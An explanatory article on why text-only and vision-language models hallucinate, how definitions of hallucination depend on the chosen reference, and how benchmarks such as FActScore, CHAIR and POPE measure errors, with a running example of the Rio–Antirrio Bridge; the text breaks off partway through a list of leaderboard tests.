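# Mitigating hallucination in text-only and vision-language models: how the target differs

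## How text-only and vision-language models produce false statements

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that continue text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Vision-language models (also called VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs) do the same work, but users can include images in the input. Both kinds of model sometimes produce false statements that are as fluent as their correct answers. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though what counts as one depends on what the answer has to agree with.

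A user might give a text-only model the name of the Rio–Antirrio Bridge in Greece and ask when it opened (2004). Another might upload an uncaptioned photo showing all four of the bridge's towers and ask a vision-language model how many there are. The two models use much the same machinery to write their answers, but the vision-language model goes through several extra stages before it produces the first word, and errors can occur at any of them.

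### Writing one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In Gemma 4, a family of openly released models, the list has about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every entry on the list as the next token. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes a new set of probabilities for the position after that. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for making this choice, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps:

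P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In practice, every factor also depends on the user's question. The loop ends when the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Adam Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe a basic chatbot as just this predictor applied repeatedly.

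The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty. This penalty reflects truth only indirectly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Those examples are enough for it to learn spelling and bracket matching, which follow rules that recur throughout the text, but not a stranger's birthday, which no pattern predicts and for which, as Horokh and Rizzo note, there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one.

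A bridge's opening date is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday. You can't work out from the name "Rio–Antirrio" that the bridge opened in 2004. The training text may repeat the date hundreds of times for a famous bridge, but give it once or not at all for a minor road bridge. Even when the date is rare or missing, the model still gives plausible years the highest probabilities, because a year normally follows "the bridge opened in".

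Decoding, the procedure that picks the token, also matters. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) represents the probabilities as pieces of a stick laid end to end. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the stick, which hits long pieces often and short ones occasionally.

In an invented example, a model gives 2004 a probability of 60%, 2003 a probability of 25%, and 1998, the year construction began, the remaining 15%. (The example treats the year as one token, but Gemma 4 splits numbers into digits, so each digit of the year constrains the next.) Greedy decoding writes 2004. Plain sampling writes a wrong year 40% of the time, even though the model ranks the right year first. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the odds by replacing each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5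 the probability of 2004 rises to about 81%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 47%. Two other common settings exclude the less probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold.

None of these settings adds information. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) makes this point about temperature. If the model had assigned a 60% probability to 2003, greedy decoding would give that wrong year on every run.

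### Memory and input

An answer can draw on two sources of information. One is parametric memory, which is whatever the model can state from its trained weights alone. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace this knowledge of the world to pretraining. Later training, first on sample instructions and responses and then on human preferences, mostly turns a model that completes text into one that answers questions. The text-only user supplied only the bridge's name, so "2004" has to come from parametric memory.

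The information needed for an answer can also be in the input, which includes the question itself and any pasted article, search results, or image. If the user pastes in an encyclopedia entry on the bridge, the model can read the date there instead of recalling it. The tower question depends on the input from the start, since the user asks about the bridge in the photo.

The model's weights and the input jointly determine a single set of probabilities for the next token, and no separate mechanism selects one source or the other. Users therefore can't tell from the token alone whether the model copied "2004" from the article or recalled it from training, or whether it based the answer "four" on the photo.

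### From a photo to visual tokens

A language model cannot take in pixels directly, so most vision-language models put a vision encoder and a connector in front of it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual arrangement, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the same three parts in a more recent system.

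Software first resizes the photo and cuts it into small square patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4, uses images of 896 by 896 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches.

The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. It processes the patches together, so the vector for a patch of grey concrete can also reflect the cables and water around it. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on images paired with captions. In CLIP, a widely used method, training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

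Processing thousands of vectors per image takes a lot of computation, so most designs merge neighbouring vectors. Gemma 3 averages them into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. With Gemma 4, the user can set a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 vectors per image, each covering 48 by 48 pixels. A higher maximum allows finer detail but takes more computation.

Next, a connector converts the vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's own tokens. The connector is often small. Gemma 3 uses a single layer of multiplication, and Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network that also merges every four vectors into one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the Qwen 2.5 models, visual tokens go into the language model's context just like the vectors for ordinary words. But a visual token is not an entry on the word list, so the word "tower"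 appears in the sequence only if the user typed it.

The language model then generates the answer one token at a time, as a text-only model does. At each step, it computes probabilities for the next token from the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far, and the decoding method selects a token.

*NeoMME* (2026) lists several other designs, including Flamingo, which feeds visual information into the language model through additional layers, and Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 also has none. It multiplies the raw colour values of each 48-pixel square by one large matrix and passes the result to the language model. Removing the encoder removes a component that can lose detail, but a language model still writes the answer.

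The language model in a vision-language model has usually been trained on far more text than images. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the vision encoder has 550 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. Qwen Team started from a finished text model, first trained only the connector, and then trained the vision encoder, connector and language model together on a mixture that still included plain text. Kimi Team started from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and continued with about 15 trillion more of text and images combined. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), they recommend keeping the visual share of such a mixture low and introducing visual data early. Bai and colleagues write that paired image-and-text data is much scarcer than text.

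### Where each answer can go wrong

A model may get the opening date wrong for several reasons. The training text may have lacked the date or contained a wrong one. It may also have included the right date alongside others that are easily confused with it, such as the start of construction or the opening of a different Greek bridge. The model may have learned the fact too weakly for 2004 to be the most probable answer. Decoding may pick a less probable year. Later training can make the problem worse if it rewards confident guesses over admissions of ignorance, as OpenAI argues most current scoring does.

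The tower count can also fail in decoding, but it can go wrong earlier, when the image is resized and converted to visual tokens. Resizing may shrink a distant tower to a few pixels. In Gemma 3's grid, a tower ten pixels wide takes up less than a fifth of the width of its square and shares a visual token with sky and sea. If the photographer stood near the road and looked along the deck, two far towers may fall into the same square. *ResVision* (2026), which examines the encoder of a newer Qwen model, reports that grid boundaries can also split one object between neighbouring tokens.

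The encoder may also discard information that the grid preserved. In their survey, Liu and colleagues argue that CLIP-style training favours the most prominent objects in a picture and neglects finer details, such as how many of something there are. A caption that reads "a bridge at sunset" does little to train the network to represent the number of towers. They also blame low resolution, citing early models that used images 224 or 336 pixels a side. Newer systems have eased that limit considerably, but the argument about captions does not depend on resolution.

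The connector may then translate the encoder's vectors poorly, leaving the information present but in a form the language model cannot use well. Finally, the visual tokens may hold everything needed to count to four but have too little influence on the next word. Kimi Team mention this fault in their own model, which sometimes ignored images altogether at an intermediate stage of training.

A user who reads "three towers" cannot tell which of these things happened, but the right fix depends on the cause. A sharper image may restore a tower that resizing erased, but it does little for a model whose answer hardly depends on the image.

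### The language prior

The last of those faults is called the language prior, a model's tendency to continue with what is usual in text, whatever the image shows. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it similarly, as reliance on statistical patterns in text.

Suppose a vision-language model says that the bridge in a photo has two towers. Someone who had only read about bridges could reasonably guess the same, since so many well-known large bridges have two. "Two" is also a reasonable guess for almost any question about quantity. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the "How many" questions in a widely used set of questions about photographs. A model trained on such questions can learn to answer many of them correctly without using the pictures, and this habit then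 leads it to give the wrong answer when a bridge has four towers.

The prior is a normal result of next-word prediction, and the same regularities lead a text-only model to write a year after "opened in". Errors can arise when the image conflicts with the prior, and experiments are needed to determine how much each influences the output. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), for example, separates the clarity of the image from the strength of the prior.

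A vision-language model can correctly say how many towers a bridge has without counting them, which makes its correct answers harder to interpret. A model that always says "two" is right about the Golden Gate Bridge. A model shown the Rio–Antirrio Bridge might recognise it and recall from parametric memory that it has four towers. Neither answer shows that the model could count the towers of an unfamiliar bridge.

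### The families of remedy

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of text-only models, groups remedies for hallucination into prompting, retrieval, reasoning and training. A survey by Liu and colleagues groups remedies for vision-language models by the part of the system they repair. Most of the remedies in both surveys fall into six families.

Training changes the weights, for example by making a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. Decoding methods change how the model picks the next token without changing the weights. Activation editing alters the numbers inside the network while it computes an answer. Adding evidence gives the model more input, such as a retrieved article on the bridge or an enlarged crop of the photo. Checking compares a draft answer with a source, a second model or a second attempt, and corrects or discards what fails. Abstention lets the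 model decline, so if fog hides half the bridge in a photo, it can reply that two towers are visible and there may be more.

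## Deciding what the output must agree with

Researchers have to decide what makes an answer wrong before they can choose a remedy or count errors. They often leave this choice unstated, and they don't all make the same one. Suppose the input contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that a researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might accept it as true. Readers can't interpret a claim that a technique reduces hallucinations by 40% unless they know which standard the developer used.

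### One definition, many references

Emmy Liu and colleagues argue that the existing definitions share one structure and that researchers simply fill it in differently. The structure has four parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever settles what is true for the task. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R): the possible states of the world, the possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and the rules that determine which states and histories can go together. In practice it might be a source document, a database, a chess position or a dated copy of Wikipedia.
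- The view, V(W, x), is the part of that world that the model can observe when it receives the input x.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two disagree, for example "the document overrides memory".
- The truth function, T, takes a single claim c and returns one of three values, true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

Let C(y) be the set of claims that a user can find in an output y. The output hallucinates if and only if at least one of those claims is false:

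there is a c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false

In one of their worked examples, a model summarizes a news article about TechCorp, a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. The summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised the strong performance. The article is the reference, the model's input contains all of it, and the policy doesn't let outside knowledge override it. The revenue claim is therefore true and the other two are false.

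Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami. The view is empty because the user supplied no documents, but the claim is still false because the record of winners lists Jon Fosse, whether or not the model has access to it. Similarly, a wrong tower count is a hallucination even if resizing erased the missing tower before the language model received anything.

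A claim with the value "unknown" does not count as a hallucination, even if the model made it up. In a third example, the model invents a capital and a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. A retrieved document contradicts the capital, but nothing settles the population, so the population claim alone would not make the output a hallucination. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, chose the opposite rule for a dataset of 20,000 answers about images, telling annotators to mark any factual claim that the image could not verify. This rule catches invented details just outside the frame, but it also counts true background remarks as errors. The same captions would get different error counts under the two rules, even with the same reference.

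Mickus and colleagues regard expressions of uncertainty as desirable, so they do not count "It looks like a ferry" as a hallucination. Emmy Liu and colleagues likewise warn against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true".

Their definition is meant to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, excluding cases where the model has some signal of its own uncertainty but training has rewarded confident answers anyway. The formal condition cannot separate the two because it depends only on the claims in the output. It is still enough for judging answers, where a hallucination is a claim that is false by the reference the task sets, regardless of why the model produced it.

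Nor does the definition supply the reference. Emmy Liu and colleagues concede that open-ended questions come with no complete record of the world, so evaluators have to pick a bounded source and name its version. (Their companion benchmark, HalluWorld, avoids the problem by using artificial worlds such as chess, where a program can check every claim.)

The table applies the scheme to five tasks. The first three rows follow the scheme's original examples, and the two image rows extend it using the bridge photo.

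| Task | Reference | What the model can use | Conflict policy | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question answering | Facts about the world | The question and parametric memory | World facts override memory | Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature |
| Document summary | The document | The whole document | The document overrides outside knowledge | TechCorp exceeded expectations |
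| Retrieval-backed answering | The document collection and world knowledge | The retrieved documents and memory | Retrieved documents override memory | The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt |
| Image description | The image | Visual tokens made from the image | The image overrides memory | The bridge in the photo has three towers (it shows four) |
| Image question that needs outside facts | The image for what it shows, world facts for the rest | Visual tokens, the question and memory | The image settles which bridge it is, world facts settle when it opened | This is the Rio–Antirrio Bridge, which opened in 1998 |

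The scheme also helps to sort remedies. Retrieval changes the model's input, while further training can improve its knowledge of the world. A model may get better at staying close to documents and worse at stating facts, because tests of the two abilities use different references.

### How the word came to cover so much

In text, hallucination first meant output that departed from its source. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material", whether or not they were true of the world.

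Summarisation researchers adopted a similar standard. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles and mark anything the article did not support. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. One article about London's mayoral election never gave the year. A summary correctly added "2016", but the year still counted as an extrinsic hallucination.

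In their 2020 study, Maynez and colleagues reported that researchers already disagreed about whether true additions to a summary should count as errors. They were willing to accept those that improved the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that such additions could do so. The choice affected few cases at the time, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the 2020 study were wrong. But the pretrained models in that study had the highest share of true additions, which suggests that the choice matters more as models learn more about the world.

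Chatbots then introduced a large class of answers with no source document. To cover these answers, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the answer. The survey's example is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region.

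Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to the first half of this division. They count an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and they treat factuality as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, its answer is out of date but, by their definition, not a hallucination. They separate the two problems because declining to answer can prevent an invention but cannot supply newer facts. However, outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on (the paper's own tests assume that Wikipedia was included), and the user receives a false answer either way. The definition is therefore more useful for finding the cause of an error than for deciding whether an answer contains one.

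Computer vision researchers first used "hallucination" for something useful, the plausible detail a program adds when it enlarges a low-resolution picture, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025). The word came to mean a fault when programs began to describe pictures. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied captions that named objects missing from the scene, such as a bench under a woman talking on her phone, or a fork beside a plate of broccoli.

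These object hallucinations remained the main concern for years. Bai and colleagues added categories for wrong attributes, such as calling a tree's blossoms pink when they are another colour, and wrong relations between objects that are present. Mickus and colleagues also label misread text and miscounts. Zhiyuan Chen and colleagues applied the distinction between faithfulness and factuality to vision-language models, which can fail in either way, as text-only models can.

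The two goals are factual consistency, which is agreement with established facts about the world, and visual grounding, which is agreement with what the supplied image shows, reached by using the image. If a model recognises the Rio–Antirrio Bridge and recalls its four towers instead of counting them, its answer is not visually grounded, even if it matches the image.

### The argument that images change the target

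Bai and colleagues observe that research on text-only models deals with conflicts with facts or context, while research on multimodal models deals mainly with conflicts between text and image. They infer that findings about text-only models do not simply transfer. They leave the intermediate steps implicit, but the argument can run as follows:

1. In a closed-book text question, meaning one with no document attached, the input lacks the answer, so parametric memory must supply it.
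2. In an image question, the input holds the answer, so memory can intrude.
3. Some remedies work by changing how much the output depends on memory and how much on the input.
4. Such a remedy may therefore help with one kind of question and harm the other.

The first premise is true almost by definition, and the question about the bridge's opening date is an example. But many text tasks, such as writing a summary or answering from search results, are not closed-book, so the premise does not apply to them.

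The second premise fits the tower count well if all four towers are visible. It needs qualifying, though, because a model must have learned what towers look like before it can count them. The error comes from a more specific expectation, for example, that large bridges have two towers. A remedy that removed everything the model had learned about bridges would remove the error, but it would also remove the model's ability to answer. Other image questions, such as when the bridge opened, need memory as much as any text question does.

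The third premise applies to only some remedies. Suppose a decoding method favours tokens whose probability rises when the model is given the input. That could help with the towers if the answer "two" came from the language prior. It can do little for the opening date, because the input contains no date, and it could hurt if it weakened a correct memory. More training on facts about bridges might fix the date but strengthen the expectation of two towers. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding does not inherently favour either memory or input.

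So the conclusion is sound but modest. It shows that a particular class of remedies can cause harm, but only experiments can determine how often and how much. Its strength also depends on the choice of examples, because closed-book recall and counting visible objects are opposite extremes, and many real requests fall between them.

### Where the reference is hard to fix

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that says a bridge opened in 2003, when it actually opened in 2004. If the output must agree with the document, "2003" is correct and "2004" is a hallucination, even though it is the true year. Bang and colleagues accept this consequence in a similar case, where a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. They count "Paris" as a hallucination when the model is asked where the games took place according to the document. Maynez and colleagues prefer a more tolerant rule, which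 accepts additions that are factual with respect to both the document and background knowledge, but it doesn't resolve the bridge example because no opening year agrees with both.

A summary can avoid the dilemma by attributing the date, as in "According to the article, the bridge opened in 2003." This is true whether it is checked against the article or the world, because it is a claim about the article. However, attribution does not settle what the user wanted. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world if the user asks who holds the office today, and correct if the user asks who held it according to the document. The conflict policy therefore depends on the request as well as the material supplied.

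A photo of a five-legged dog is easier to judge. If the user asks how many legs this animal has, the answer is five, because the question is about the animal in the picture and the policy is that the image overrides memory. Models have done badly on this kind of question. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report 2.5% accuracy for five models on pictures of mammals with an added leg. The same models had made no counting errors on the unaltered pictures in a preliminary check. If the user attaches the same photo but asks how many legs dogs normally have, the answer is four, because the image is no longer the reference.

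Suppose someone edits one tower out of a picture of the Rio–Antirrio Bridge, which has four, and asks how many towers the bridge has. A model that lets the image override its memory will answer "three" and pass the forgery on as fact. A model that relies on memory will answer "four", which is right about the bridge but wrong about the picture. The question could refer to the bridge in Greece or the one in the photo, so a good answer gives both counts and adds that someone may have edited the image.

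Conflicts can also arise within the input. A caption supplied with the photo might describe four towers where the picture shows three. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) argues that even a model that aligned images and text perfectly would face a dilemma when the two contradict each other. Better perception helps a model detect the contradiction, but doesn't determine which source it should follow.

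A photo of a desk might show a small grey blur beside the keyboard. Most people would call it a computer mouse because of where it is. The pixels alone do not establish this, so "there is a mouse beside the keyboard" is unknown from the image, even if it is true of the real desk. Can Huang notes that when an image is ambiguous, suppressing the language prior can remove a useful inference. But the same sort of inference produced the fork in the caption studied by Rohrbach and colleagues, since forks often lie beside plates. A policy that permits guesses from context will therefore allow some errors like the fork along with useful guesses like the mouse. "Probably a mouse" is the better answer because it reports the inference without presenting it as something visible.

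Finally, suppose the user asks for the name of the bridge in a photo. Unless the photo includes a sign with the name, the name appears nowhere in the input. The model must perceive the bridge's shape and match it with a name stored in its weights. Zhiyuan Chen and colleagues class mistakes of this kind as factuality hallucinations, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. But the model may have known what both places look like and misperceived the photo. The label therefore shows which reference the answer contradicted, but not whether the model failed in perceiving the image or in recalling the name.

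While designing their annotation guidelines, Mickus and colleagues found that an annotator's background may affect whether they can infer a claim from an image. An engineer who knows the Rio–Antirrio Bridge can verify its name from a picture, but someone who doesn't recognize it would consider the name unsupported.

The landmark case also shows why a whole answer may have no single reference. In "This is the Rio–Antirrio Bridge, it has four towers and it opened in 1998", the number of towers must match the photo and the year must match the historical record. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has a category for mixed answers that describe an image correctly but get the accompanying facts wrong. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) split mixed answers into claims. Their system sends claims about objects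 to an object detector and claims about facts to a web search, then a vision-language model judges each claim using the results.

### Is the real divide between source and memory?

These cases support an objection to the whole comparison, which is that whether the answer depends on a supplied source or on memory matters more than whether the source is text or an image. Summarising an article and describing a photo are both tasks where the answer should come from the input. Memory can interfere in either task, and the model should usually follow the input when the two conflict. Answering a closed-book question about a bridge and naming the bridge in a photo both require something from memory.

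Text-only work provides good evidence for this view. Can Huang considers a decoding method that favours words supported by a supplied passage. If the passage contains a wrong date, the method can make the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual. The four-step argument predicts this kind of trade-off. Emmy Liu and colleagues also draw a parallel between vision-language models whose memory overrides the picture and retrieval systems that must choose between documents and memory.

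The objection also exposes a gap in Bai and colleagues' argument. They acknowledge that text-only hallucination includes departures from the supplied context. In those cases, the output must agree with material the model was given, much as an image description must agree with the image. The difference they identify is therefore more between describing images and recalling facts without a source than between images and text.

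The objection is largely right about the target. It also matters for research, because an experiment that compares closed-book questions with image questions changes both the location of the answer and the form of the evidence. Comparing image description with document summarization would be a fairer test of what images contribute, since the source is supplied in both cases.

### What remains special about images

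Some differences would remain even in that fairer comparison, because the form of the evidence affects how a model can use it and how people can check the output.

A reader or a program can compare a sentence from a summary with a sentence from the article and check whether one follows from the other. A photo contains no sentences, so someone must first turn what it shows into claims, and no finite list of claims captures everything in it. An article that never mentions a boat usually leaves open whether there was one, whereas a clear photo of an empty stretch of water shows that no boat is on it. If fog covers half the strait, though, a boat may be there but not visible. Can Huang points out that annotators may separate "absent" from "not visible", and suggests that the matching distinction in text is between a document that contradicts a claim and one that does not mention it.

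The model must also perceive an image before it can agree with it. When a user pastes in an article that contains "2004", those digits reach the language model intact, but a distant tower in a photo may be lost during resizing and encoding. By the definition, the photo is the reference, but the model's view is only what the visual tokens preserve. For a short document, the reference and the view are practically the same. A model could therefore always follow the rule "the image overrides memory" and still miscount. Misperceiving the image can also lead to factual errors later in an answer. *FaithSCAN* (2026) argues that reliable factual checking depends on the model first attending to the image and interpreting it correctly. If the model mistakes the Rio–Antirrio Bridge for another one, a search for the opening date may return an accurate date for the wrong bridge.

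Finally, a model usually cannot look up what an image shows. With a search tool, it can check the year a famous bridge opened because many independent sources record it, but no website records what was on a particular user's desk this morning. The model can enlarge part of the photo, or a second program can examine it, but both rely on the same pixels, and the object detector used by Xiang Chen and colleagues can make its own perceptual errors. Sometimes a search may find other pictures of a landmark or the original of a doctored news photo. *OmniHallu* (2026) applies a single claim-by-claim procedure to several kinds of media and aims to identify which parts transfer and where each medium still needs its own checks.

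## Measuring errors against facts and against images

When a task has a reference, an evaluator can count how many of a model's claims contradict it. This works in much the same way for text and images, and in both cases a model can improve its score by saying less. On image tasks, a model can also earn much of the score without using the image.

### Checking text claim by claim

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, so evaluators often split it into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. They asked models to write biographies, split the biographies into atomic claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%.

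Suppose a model writes, "The Rio–Antirrio Bridge is a cable-stayed bridge in Greece that opened in 1998 and has four towers." This sentence contains four claims, about the type of bridge, the country, the year and the number of towers. Only the year is wrong, so its FActScore is 75%. If the model leaves out the year, the score rises to 100%, although the sentence contains no additional correct facts. FActScore also excludes requests that a model declines, so a model can raise its average by answering only requests about famous people.

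Short-fact tests ask for one fact at a time, so responses don't have to be split into separate claims. SimpleQA Verified, for example, is a set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers released in 2025 after removing errors and duplicates from an earlier OpenAI test. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

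*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same scheme for its own closed-book test. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and declined 1.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. GPT-5 ranks second on plain accuracy but first on F1, by 59.7 to 57.6. It also gave about ten fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, which plain accuracy does not measure.

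AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 open-answer questions, and models get no tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100. Declining to answer doesn't lower the score, and a guess raises it on average only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

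When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. On the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the improvement is real, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

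Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct. This rate is about 57% (12 in 21) for Fable 5.2, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. Carbon therefore answers at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, but its lower net score means that it also gets fewer right. The rate can be misleading on its own. An earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. A model that small knows few obscure facts, so it must have declined almost every question it could not answer.

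### Counting objects in a caption

The standard early measure for image descriptions, CHAIR, comes from the 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues that found captions with invented benches and forks. It uses photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have labelled 80 kinds of everyday object. A program looks for those objects, and their synonyms, in a model's caption and checks each one against the labels and against captions that people wrote. It then computes two error rates:

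CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention an absent object ÷ all sentences

A photo of a meal has the caption "A bowl of broccoli sits on a dining table next to a fork. A cup stands behind it." Of the five objects mentioned (bowl, broccoli, table, fork and cup), only the fork is missing from the photo, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two sentences contains the error, so CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%. Researchers who treat the whole caption as one unit would report a CHAIRₛ of 100%.

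A model can improve both figures by stopping early. Suppose it first names the four most obvious objects in a photo, all correctly, and then four more, of which two are absent. Its CHAIRᵢ is 2/8, or 25%. If a developer makes the same model stop after the first four, CHAIRᵢ falls to zero. The model is no better at recognizing objects, and its description now covers four real objects instead of six.

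Shortening captions improves CHAIRₛ even if the later objects are no less reliable than the earlier ones. If each object has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a description of ten objects has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of containing at least one error. For four objects, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A remedy that halves CHAIRₛ may therefore only have shortened the captions.

FActScore has the same weakness, and both can be fixed by reporting how much the answer covers alongside how much of it is wrong. Some researchers deliberately measure only one of these. Mickus and colleagues, for example, judge whether a description is true of the image, not whether it is complete. This is reasonable for studying hallucination detectors but not enough for judging a remedy. Huang draws a similar lesson from published comparisons of remedies, where faithfulness, correctness, informativeness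 and coverage can change independently.

CHAIR also misses many errors, since it checks only whether listed objects are present. A caption that wrongly gives the Rio–Antirrio Bridge three towers would pass, because COCO's list contains neither bridges nor towers and CHAIR does not check numbers.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem of length by asking about one object at a time, with questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image, and the rest are about absent ones. The absent objects may be random, common in the dataset, or often found with something in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate. The last type is the hardest because the language prior favours "yes".

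Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. F1 combines different percentages here than in SimpleQA, namely precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects to which the model says "yes"). POPE also reports the overall share of "yes" answers, which helps reveal a bias. A model that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%, well above the F1 of 50% expected from coin flips.

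A less obvious shift can raise both scores. A cautious model might answer 100 questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones, and say "no" to 60 of them. A developer then adds a small constant to the model's preference for "yes", which flips its 15 least confident "no" answers. Ten of the flipped answers are about present objects and five are about absent ones.

| | Before | After |
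|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to present objects | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| "Yes" to absent objects | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| F1 | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| Share of "yes" answers | 40% | 55% |

Accuracy rises by five points and F1 by eight, but the developer has given the model no new information about any picture. The model would still rank the 100 objects in the same order from most to least likely to be there, and it now wrongly answers "yes" for twice as many absent objects. The new threshold can still be useful, since the first was too strict, but it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. An evaluator can check for that improvement by comparing models at the same share of "yes" answers. Critics of contrastive decoding, which picks words by comparing two predictions, have used POPE in this way to question its reported gains.

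### One leaderboard with four references

Cheng and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, put text and image tests side by side in December 2025. Their leaderboard averages the results of four tests:

- Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions about single facts, such as the boiling point of a chemical.
- Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, which models answer with the same web search tool.
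- Grounding asks for long answers based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images, many of which also need outside knowledge, such as the genus of a butterfly.

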